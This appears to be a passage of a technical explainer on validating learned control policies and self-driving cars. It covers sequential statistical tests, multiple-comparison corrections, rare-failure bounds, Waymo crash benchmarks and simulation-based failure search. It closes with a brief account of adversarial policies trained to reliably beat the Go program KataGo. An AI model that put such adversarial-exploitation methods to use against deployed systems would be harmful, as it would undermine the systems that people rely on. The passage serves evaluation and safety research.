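### Adding runs until the result is good enough

Suppose an approver plans 59 test runs. If none fail, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than 5% of the time. One run fails. The developer points out that one failure in 93 runs would also meet that standard, so they agree on 34 more runs, and none of those fail.

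The bound for one failure in 93 runs is just under 5%, but the controller has had two chances to pass. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass at run 59 with a probability of 4.8% and at run 93 with a probability of 2.6%, for a total of 7.5% (summed before rounding). If the approver would also have accepted two failures in 124 runs, the total is 9.3%. With no limit on extensions to the test, such a controller would eventually pass.

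Snyder, Hancock and colleagues showed the same effect in simulated comparisons between two policies. When they repeated a standard test after every run, it falsely indicated that one of two equally good policies was better more often than the intended 5% of the time. But fixing the number of runs in advance is wasteful because nobody knows how many a comparison will need.

One solution, called STEP, divides the 5% error allowance evenly across the test runs. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of runs. If it is 500, each run adds 0.01 percentage points to the allowed error, so the total allowed after 100 runs is one percentage point. Before testing begins, a computer works out which pairs of scores justify stopping after each run while staying within these limits, whatever the policies' true success rates. The evaluator can then look at the results as often as they like.

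The towel-folding policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of their 50 runs, and STEP needed only 19 runs of each to find the better one. It could not tell which of two other policies was better when they put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true success rates, the evaluator would have to allow for about 500 runs of each policy. Robotics papers typically report between 10 and 60 runs.

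STEP needs a maximum number of runs and works only with success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a method called N-SCORE that has neither restriction. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets. A sceptic claims that a new policy is no better than the old one, and the evaluator bets against the claim, starting with £1. After each pair of runs, the evaluator multiplies the money by

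1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is the fraction of the money at stake, chosen before the runs. If the sceptic is right, these bets don't make money on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. An evaluator who stops at £20 and declares the new policy better will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time when the sceptic is right, no matter when or why they looked at the results.

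The same idea works for approving a single policy. Suppose the sceptic claims that a controller fails at least 5% of the time. The approver multiplies the money by 1.04 after each safe landing and by 0.24 after each failure. For a controller that fails exactly 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1, so the bet is fair. Reaching £20 takes 77 runs if all are clean and 114 if one fails. The ordinary test needs only 59 clean runs, but the bet lets the approver continue testing for as long as they want without the risk of a false approval going above 5%.

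N-SCORE can also use partial credit, which reduces the number of runs needed to compare policies. In one simulated task from an earlier study, STEP needed 154 runs of each policy when researchers recorded only success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 38 when they scored how much of the task the robot had completed. Partial credit is useful for developers, but an approver should be wary of it, as with average reward, because a policy that usually completes more of the task may also drop the knife more often.

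Neither method deals with correlated runs. Snyder and colleagues warn that methods like N-SCORE "rely crucially" on independent runs from an unchanging distribution.

### Choosing among versions

Submitting the best of many versions can greatly raise the chance of a false approval. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that all land safely 93% of the time, below the requirement of 95%. Each has a 1.5% chance of completing 58 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 26%. Under Jiang and Yang's full rule, which also allows one failure in 92 runs, the chance that at least one version passes is 34%.

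The winner's score will also overstate how safe it is. If the developer tests each version 100 times, the best scorer will average about 97 safe landings, but it will average only 93 in its next 100 because the higher score was luck.

One remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the allowed error among the versions. With 20 versions and a total of 5%, each version gets 0.25% and needs 117 clean runs to pass instead of 59. GS and colleagues use this correction when they test a policy under nine combinations of noise and want all nine bounds to hold at once.

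The correction requires many more test runs when developers compare every version with every other, because 20 versions make 190 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by giving each comparison a share of the total error allowance and reusing it. When the evidence settles one comparison, its share passes to those still open, which then need less evidence. Developers can use a simulator to guess which comparisons will be easy. A bad guess may waste runs but doesn't make errors more likely.

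AnyRank needed about half as many real-world trials as the plain correction to rank four robot policies from RoboArena, a public benchmark. Badithela and colleagues also examined the method behind RoboArena's own leaderboard, which always produces a complete ranking. With seven policies and 2,450 trials, it ranked one policy second and another third, but with 5,106 trials it reversed their order. Even with the larger number of trials, there was too little evidence for AnyRank to separate any of the top five.

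Even if the ranking is correct, the best policy may not be good enough to approve. The simplest protection is to let the developer choose a version by any method, freeze it, and then test it on new runs. With only one candidate, 59 clean runs are again enough to show that it fails less than 5% of the time. That number is enough only if the developer gets one attempt. If the developer may submit the runner-up when the first choice fails, each version needs 72 clean runs to keep the total risk of a false approval at 5%.

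## Very rare failures and the evidence from operating experience

When the acceptable failure rate is very low, the rule of three requires more testing than anyone can do. Suppose an aircraft's control software is allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. A single failure would add about 200 years to the thousand-copy test.

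Ricky Butler and George Finelli set out this limit in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in a separate paper. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also conclude that testing alone can't establish such low failure rates for self-driving cars in a feasible time, so an approver has to combine it with other evidence, such as verification or simulation.

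A failure-free record also supports only short forecasts. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of running another 100 hours without failing is 91%. The chance is 50% for another 1,000 hours and 0.1% for another million.

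### Where the 275 million miles come from

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that their death rate is no higher. They treated each mile as an independent test run with a 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ chance of a death. The chance of n miles without a death is then (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

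n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during that driving, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A test that allows some deaths would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. That would take their hundred cars about five centuries.

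*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy hardly affects the 11-billion-mile estimate, because about 100 deaths would be expected over that distance, but it matters a great deal for much safer cars. For a car that is 80% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the distance required even with a perfect record. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

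Another reply was to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, because seat belts and airbags will protect people whoever is driving. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) answered that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

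Using crash counts to estimate the risk of death also assumes that the same share of crashes will be deadly as with human drivers. A learned policy might have very few minor collisions and still occasionally do something lethal that a person wouldn't. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and a crash count would include this as one ordinary injury crash.

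### Adding what the approver already believes

Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference as a way to use other evidence. Nobody can justify a detailed prior covering every possible failure rate, and the result depends heavily on the prior when there are few or no failures. They therefore ask only for a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most one-hundredth of the human rate. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leaves the approver least confident after the test.

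If nobody has died, the worst prior has just two possibilities. It assigns the 90% to a car with exactly one-hundredth of the human death rate, the highest rate the approver's belief allows. It assigns the remaining 10% to a car just above the human rate, because among cars that miss the target, that one is the most likely to complete a long drive without a death.

The approver therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good car, and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. Let p be the human death rate and ε one-hundredth of it. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^((p − ε)n), so the approver needs

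n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of 275 million, but the driving adds very little to the conclusion. It multiplies the odds by only 2.1, starting from the 9 to 1 set by the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. Without the prior, we could conclude from such a record only that the death rate is less than about four times the human one.

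The table shows how much depends on the starting belief.

| Prior belief that the car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers | Confidence, after 69 million clean miles, that it is at least as safe as they are | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 476 million |
| 50% | 68% | 273 million |
| 90% | 95% | 69 million |
| 95% | 98% | None |

An approver who starts out 95% sure needs no evidence from driving, so the argument should be about where the 90% or 95% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety system, separate from the learned policy, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The approver would estimate it from how often similarly verified systems later turned out to be free of faults. They accept that researchers still have to work out how to support such strong beliefs.

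A single death greatly weakens the case that the car is safe. With the same 90% prior, the formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the ordinary method. The approver said only that the good car's death rate was at most one-hundredth of the human rate. After a death, the worst prior consistent with this assumes that the good car would practically never kill anyone, so the death is very strong evidence that this isn't the good car.

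### The robotaxi record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
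| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be luck. Waymo also estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Based on this estimate, Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, although 841 is an estimate, not a minimum.

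*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an outside check. The researchers read the crash reports that companies had to file with the US government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The difference varied widely between cities.

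| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. That range is too wide for the result to be either alarming or reassuring. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate 84% below its benchmark.

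### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways, were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be an average of 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and a 33% chance of none.

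The longer record is almost long enough to support a conclusion about deaths. Waymo counts about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, unless a missing police report kept a fatal crash out of the count. With no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. It would be 1.7 with one, 2.3 with two and 2.9 with three. The bound would be below the human rate of 2.2 only if there had been no fatal crashes or one. Koopman's view that no company has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths is therefore still reasonable, though it may not be for much longer.

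Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts deaths. Driverless Future points out that one crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes would be a better measure of drivers. On its figures, which include 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, counting fatal crashes instead would raise the required test distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

The human benchmark for a fleet should also count crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because the fleet's own figure counts each of its cars that crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. For human drivers across the United States, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet that drove exactly like the average person would look 74% worse than average if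 it were compared with the lower figure.

### Which human drivers, on which roads

Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas. Its human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reported reduction in injury crashes for a city depends heavily on the benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of the human rate. They used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo used local data, gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and added an allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own estimate of the human rate, but 47% lower than Teoh and colleagues' estimate.

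Waymo's approach is better in principle, because its cars spend much of their time on dense city streets, where there are more crashes. It depends on modelling by Waymo, which has an interest in the result, although the company publishes the data others need to repeat the modelling. Both benchmarks show an improvement in San Francisco, but an approver should check the adjustment before relying on the 90%.

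Matching by location leaves some differences. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo has no human mileage data by time of day to adjust for this. Its five areas get little snow, and both comparisons leave out freeways. An approver can't use these results to support driving on freeways or in snow.

Under-reporting mostly makes human drivers look safer by comparison. The US road safety regulator estimates that police don't learn of 32% of injury crashes and an even larger share of minor ones. Companies with driverless cars had to report almost any contact until June 2025, and still report more completely than people do. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the crashes in their sample were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Waymo's allowance for unreported injuries has only a modest effect on its result. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the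 reduction from 82% to about 74%.

Waymo's benchmark is also easier to beat than the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft principles. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate directly. But if they crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

Insurance claims help show whether robotaxis are safer only because they are newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. The rates were 88% and 92% below those of human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% below those of people driving recent models, so newer cars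 explain little of the difference. Claims data also don't depend on police reports, but the injury estimate is rough because it is based on only two claims.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from all companies with human ones and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% less frequent for Waymo.

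Jang also found a weakness in relying on the written descriptions in crash reports, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had hit the other one. A language model that read only the descriptions reached the same conclusion in seven of them. Some descriptions also left out injuries and airbag deployments recorded elsewhere in the same report. Teoh and colleagues used these descriptions to decide which crashes to count, although they also counted any crash whose report recorded an airbag deployment.

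### Why disengagement counts mislead

During road tests, a human safety driver usually sits behind the wheel. A disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the safety driver takes it. California publishes companies' disengagement reports. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, so a falling disengagement rate can look like quick proof of improving safety.

Zhao and colleagues warn against using disengagement rates this way. Safety drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, and sometimes miss a dangerous mistake that happens to have no consequences. As the car gets better, they may trust it more and watch it less closely. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and the safety driver at first catches 90% of them. If months of uneventful driving reduce that to 45%, the number of disengagements for dangerous mistakes halves,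 even though the car is no safer. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less.

Even an accurate downward trend would not justify approval, because the latest update may have made the car worse. A forecast based on the trend wouldn't show this until failures began. Zhao and colleagues still consider disengagements useful for planning tests and for finding faults before they cause a crash.

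### Miles from other cities and earlier software

Experience in one city is weak evidence about another. In the work on insurance pricing, Jang used crash reports from four cities to test how well data from any three predicted the fourth. A single average rate predicted very badly. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better, but their predictions for new places were very uncertain. For Miami, where the model had no local data, the 95% range ran from 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles.

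Even that range may be too optimistic. Jang's central forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, while the observed rates in the four cities are between 2.9 and 10.2. The forecasts seem to leave out the model's estimate for the software version that did most of the driving. Including it would raise them about sixfold. An insurer or regulator should correct the forecasts before using them.

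Software changes create a similar problem, because an approver has to decide about a particular frozen version, which may not have driven any of the recorded miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, which shows how its service has performed so far. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology. Roughly a third of the 271.3 million miles come from the first half of 2026. Waymo says these results don't establish whether a new release is safe enough, and it relies on its separate release process for that.

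Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a new version must drive, given the old version's record. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the approver had the same 90% prior belief in it as before. If the approver is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the approver is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is far more than the old version needed.

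The seemingly absurd last result comes from the worst prior consistent with the approver's beliefs. Under that prior, in the 20% of cases where the update did harm, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one's death rate is just above the human rate. The old version's clean record can't rule that out, so the evidence against it has to come from miles driven by the new version. An approver who wants to reuse old miles therefore needs strong evidence that the update did no harm.

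How quickly a new version can build its own record depends on the severity of the crashes being tested. To show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, at Waymo's benchmark rates, the version would have to drive about 800,000 miles without one. For serious-injury crashes the distance is about 14 million miles, and for fatal crashes, using the IIHS rate, it is about 136 million. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a release installed across the whole fleet could pass the injury test within days, but the fatal-crash test would take eight or nine months at the pace of early 2026. All of this driving would happen after approval, and a newer release might replace this one before the test was over.

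## Searching a simulator for failures

Most real-world evidence about very rare failures arrives only after approval. In a simulator, developers can look for such failures beforehand, because they can make strong gusts or reckless drivers as common as they like. They may want to find any run in which the policy fails (falsification) or to work out how often it would fail under a stated operating distribution (estimation).

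Let x be the sequence of chance disturbances in a test run, such as gusts, sensor errors and other drivers' actions, and let P(x) be its probability. As Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, falsification looks for any x that makes the policy fail. Estimation adds up P(x) over all such x.

An approver mainly needs the estimate of how likely the policy is to fail. In a setting like city driving, it is trivial to show that failures exist, as *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) points out. For example, no driver could stop if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van a metre in front of the car. Falsification, the search for individual failures, is more useful to developers, who can study each failure and perhaps fix it.

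### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling is the method used so far, counting the failures in N random test runs. Its estimate of the failure probability p has a typical relative error of

√((1 − p) / (pN))

For a policy that fails once in 100,000 runs, getting this error down to 10% takes

N = (1 − p) / (p × 0.1²) ≈ 10 million runs

of which about 100 would fail. One run of a racing simulator that Sinha and colleagues used takes up to a minute, so ten million could occupy a single computer for 19 years.

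The safer a policy is, the more simulated runs it takes to find its failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car with a noisy sensor crossing an intersection where there was one other car. When the other car came from the north, they found 1,892 collisions in 2.5 million runs. When it came from the south, like the car under test, they found only 1,028 in 707 million runs. All these runs took three weeks on a computer cluster, even though the simulator was very simple.

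### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (Lee, 2018) trains a second learner to make the policy fail. At each time step, the second learner chooses a disturbance in the environment, the policy reacts, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. Lee used the method to find near-collisions between aircraft that a prototype collision avoidance system failed to prevent.

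*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a reward for the learner with two main parts. The first is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances reduce the reward more. The second is a penalty for ending a run without a failure, equal to the distance by which the policy avoided one. The penalty steers the learner first towards near misses and then towards failures. Because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, the failing run with the highest reward is also the most probable one.

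In Corso and Kochenderfer's simulation of a left turn, the oncoming car does one of seven things every 0.18 seconds. It behaves normally with a probability of 0.976, brakes or accelerates moderately with a probability of 0.01 each, and makes one of four larger changes, such as switching its turn signal, with a probability of 0.001 each. Suppose the car under test would crash if the signal came on at the fourth of 20 steps and nothing else unusual happened. That sequence has a probability of 0.001 × 0.976¹⁹, or about 1 in 1,600. A crash that needs three of the larger changes at particular steps has a probability of about 1 in 1.5 billion. Ordinary falsification might find either crash, but adaptive stress testing is designed to find the more likely one.

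The 1 in 1,600 is the probability of a single failure sequence, not of failure overall. If the signal would cause a crash at any of ten different steps, the overall failure probability is at least ten times as high, and thousands of less likely sequences might add more. The learner may also miss the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than an older tree-search method did.

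Corso and Kochenderfer search for a description that covers many related failures, such as "the other car signals at some point in the first two seconds". They write these descriptions in a formal logic that translates easily into English, so a person can judge whether the situation is plausible. Lee also describes a version that looks for disturbances under which one system fails and another does not. That would suit an approver deciding whether a software update did any harm.

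### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling uses a similar idea for estimation. The tester draws runs from a different distribution, Q(x), in which dangerous conditions are more common, and then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all failed runs

Suppose strong gusts occur in one landing in 1,000, but the tester simulates them in half of all runs. A failure in gusts then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of 1,000 simulated landings fail, all in gusts, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. Plain sampling would have produced about one gusty landing in 1,000 runs.

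Now suppose that one calm landing also fails. Its weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so this one failure raises the estimate from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 455. Failures in conditions that the tester has made rarer seldom turn up, but each one changes the estimate a lot. The tester therefore needs some idea of where all the important failures are to choose Q well.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

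With splitting, the tester doesn't have to choose Q in advance. Suppose a rocket fails if it lands more than 15 metres from the centre of its pad. The tester simulates 1,000 landings and finds that the worst tenth miss by more than 4 metres. They copy those landings, alter the gusts slightly, and keep altered versions that still miss by more than 4 metres, making sure likelier gusts remain more common. This produces 1,000 new landings, of which the worst tenth might miss by more than 7 metres. If it takes five such stages to reach 15 metres, the failure probability is about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

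Sinha and colleagues' method, neural bridge sampling, replaces these hard cut-offs with gradual ones. Let f(x) be a safety score, with a failure when it is at or below a limit γ. At stage k, the method gives each possible run a weight of

ρₖ(x) = P(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(0, f(x) − γ))

At first β is zero, so the runs follow the operating distribution. As β rises, failures keep their full weight and safe runs lose weight, with the safest losing the most.

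At each stage the algorithm raises β by a small enough amount that enough of the current runs remain useful. It copies the runs that have kept most of their weight and drops many of the others. It then adjusts the conditions in each run in many small steps that favour both more probable conditions and lower safety scores. A neural network transforms the distribution of the resulting runs into a standard bell curve, which makes successive stages overlap more and improves the estimate.

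Let Zₖ be the total weight of all possible runs at stage k. If there are K stages, the failure probability is

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_K₋₁) × (share of the final runs that fail)

The algorithm estimates each ratio from the runs on both sides of the step, which is the "bridge" in its name. It divides the average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over the runs from stage k − 1 by the average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over the runs from stage k. In theory, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of log p. If the failure rate fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, the method would need about four times as much computation, and plain sampling would need 100,000 times as much.

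Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the task. The table shows their published errors converted to typical relative errors.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
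| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For Rocket 1, plain sampling would have needed about 4.3 million runs to reduce the error to 10%. The engineers' limit was one failure in 100,000 landings, and only neural bridge sampling could show with confidence that Rocket 1 failed more often than that.

The mountain car is a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. Splitting did worse than plain sampling on this task because the conditions that cause failure form a very irregular region. Other researchers had proved that the controller works whenever the car starts from rest within a certain range of positions. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and the controller sometimes failed.

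The last two systems are learned policies that drive a racing car using images. Their average rewards were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but one failed badly about 2.6 times as often as the other. That ratio is rough because it comes from about 50 and 19 failures in two million runs each.

### Dangerous traffic for real cars

In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used trained virtual drivers to speed up tests of real cars. The car drives on an empty test track while its software responds to virtual vehicles, some of which behave dangerously. Most ordinary driving involves no danger, so the researchers trained the virtual drivers only on the critical moments. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the saving as 99.99% of test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor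 of 1,000.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how a later version chooses the dangerous manoeuvres. For each nearby vehicle, they multiply the natural probability of every manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary, and the others drive normally. The weight of a run is a product over its time steps:

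W = ∏ₖ P(uₖ | sₖ) / Q(uₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do next. If human drivers cut in once in 10,000 opportunities and the adversary does so once in 10, each cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.001.

The printed formula for the adversary's behaviour can't be right, because it takes probabilities that already add up to 1 and multiplies them by 3,000. All the weights depend on that behaviour, so an approver should ask for the code.

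Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track. They estimated one crash per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed specific faults. The car got stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged in at a particular position, a fault the developers fixed. It also took its right of way when other drivers clearly weren't going to stop.

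This result doesn't show how well the method would work on a car that rarely crashes. At one crash per 332 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The faster method matters for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need about 33 million miles to produce as many. Liu and colleagues also gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles, so the crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by perception errors.

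A search may also produce crashes that would rarely happen on a real road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide how simulated drivers form an intention, become aware of a risk and react to it.

### A small error bar around the wrong number

Suppose a landing controller fails in one landing per million because of very strong tailwinds and in nine per million because of very strong headwinds. If wind along the runway follows a bell curve, the failures begin 4.75 standard deviations from the average on the tailwind side and 4.29 on the headwind side. A tester discovers only the tailwind failures and centres the importance sampling on them. After 10,000 runs, about half of which fail, the tester estimates one failure per million landings, with an estimated relative error of about 2%, although the true rate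 is ten per million.

In theory, importance sampling gives the right answer on average, because a headwind failure would have a weight of at least 56 trillion, enough to make up for all the runs without one. But such a failure would occur only about once in ten billion billion runs, so every practical test would miss it and give the same wrong answer.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. It warns that splitting can also miss a type of failure with no sign of it in the results.

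*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a generative model to produce sensor errors that cause collisions at a four-way intersection. Collisions with cars from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed collisions with cars from other directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved the problem, but this was possible only because the researchers knew the four directions in advance.

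An estimate that misses one type of failure is too low by that type's share of the total. If the tester had found the headwind failures and missed the tailwind ones, the estimate would have been only 10% too low. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that finding every important region can take a prohibitive amount of computation when many conditions vary at once.

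A batch of plain runs is a useful check on the original estimate. If the controller really fails once per million landings, a million plain runs have only a 0.4% chance of producing five or more failures. If it fails ten times per million, the chance is 97%. The check takes far more runs than the 10,000 behind the original estimate, but far fewer than plain sampling would need to measure the rate precisely.

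Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead. They train a neural network to mark out a region of conditions that contains every failure, along with some safe runs, and estimate the probability of that region. If the network is poor, the bound is too high, which is the safer error for someone deciding whether to approve the policy. The bound is guaranteed only if making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This may not hold for gusts, because a stronger one could push the aircraft back towards the runway.

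Liu and colleagues' method has a related weakness. The testers don't know how the car will react, so they use a model of a human driver to judge which manoeuvres are dangerous. A learned policy might crash in a situation that any person would handle easily, but the method wouldn't make that situation more common, so a short test would probably miss it.

### When a search finds no failures

The rule of three applies when runs are drawn at random and none fails. It does not apply when a search algorithm finds no failures, and such a result puts no bound on the failure probability. The algorithm may have missed the scenarios that cause failures, or the simulator may not include them. Corso and Kochenderfer's left-turn scenario involves only two cars, so searching it could not reveal a failure to notice pedestrians.

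Liu and colleagues try to conclude more from tests that find no failures. Besides the crash-rate test, they check 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and choose test cases that cover a range of distances and speeds. Autoware passed six of the 14. It avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases, each run three times. Liu and colleagues state a 95% confidence level for such tests, but this assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. For cut-ins, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This is risky, because the roundabout fault occurred only when the two cars were in a specific relative position.

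### The attacks on Go programs

The board game Go offers the clearest evidence that a policy can be excellent on average and still fail reliably in some situations. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen version of it. Their best attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

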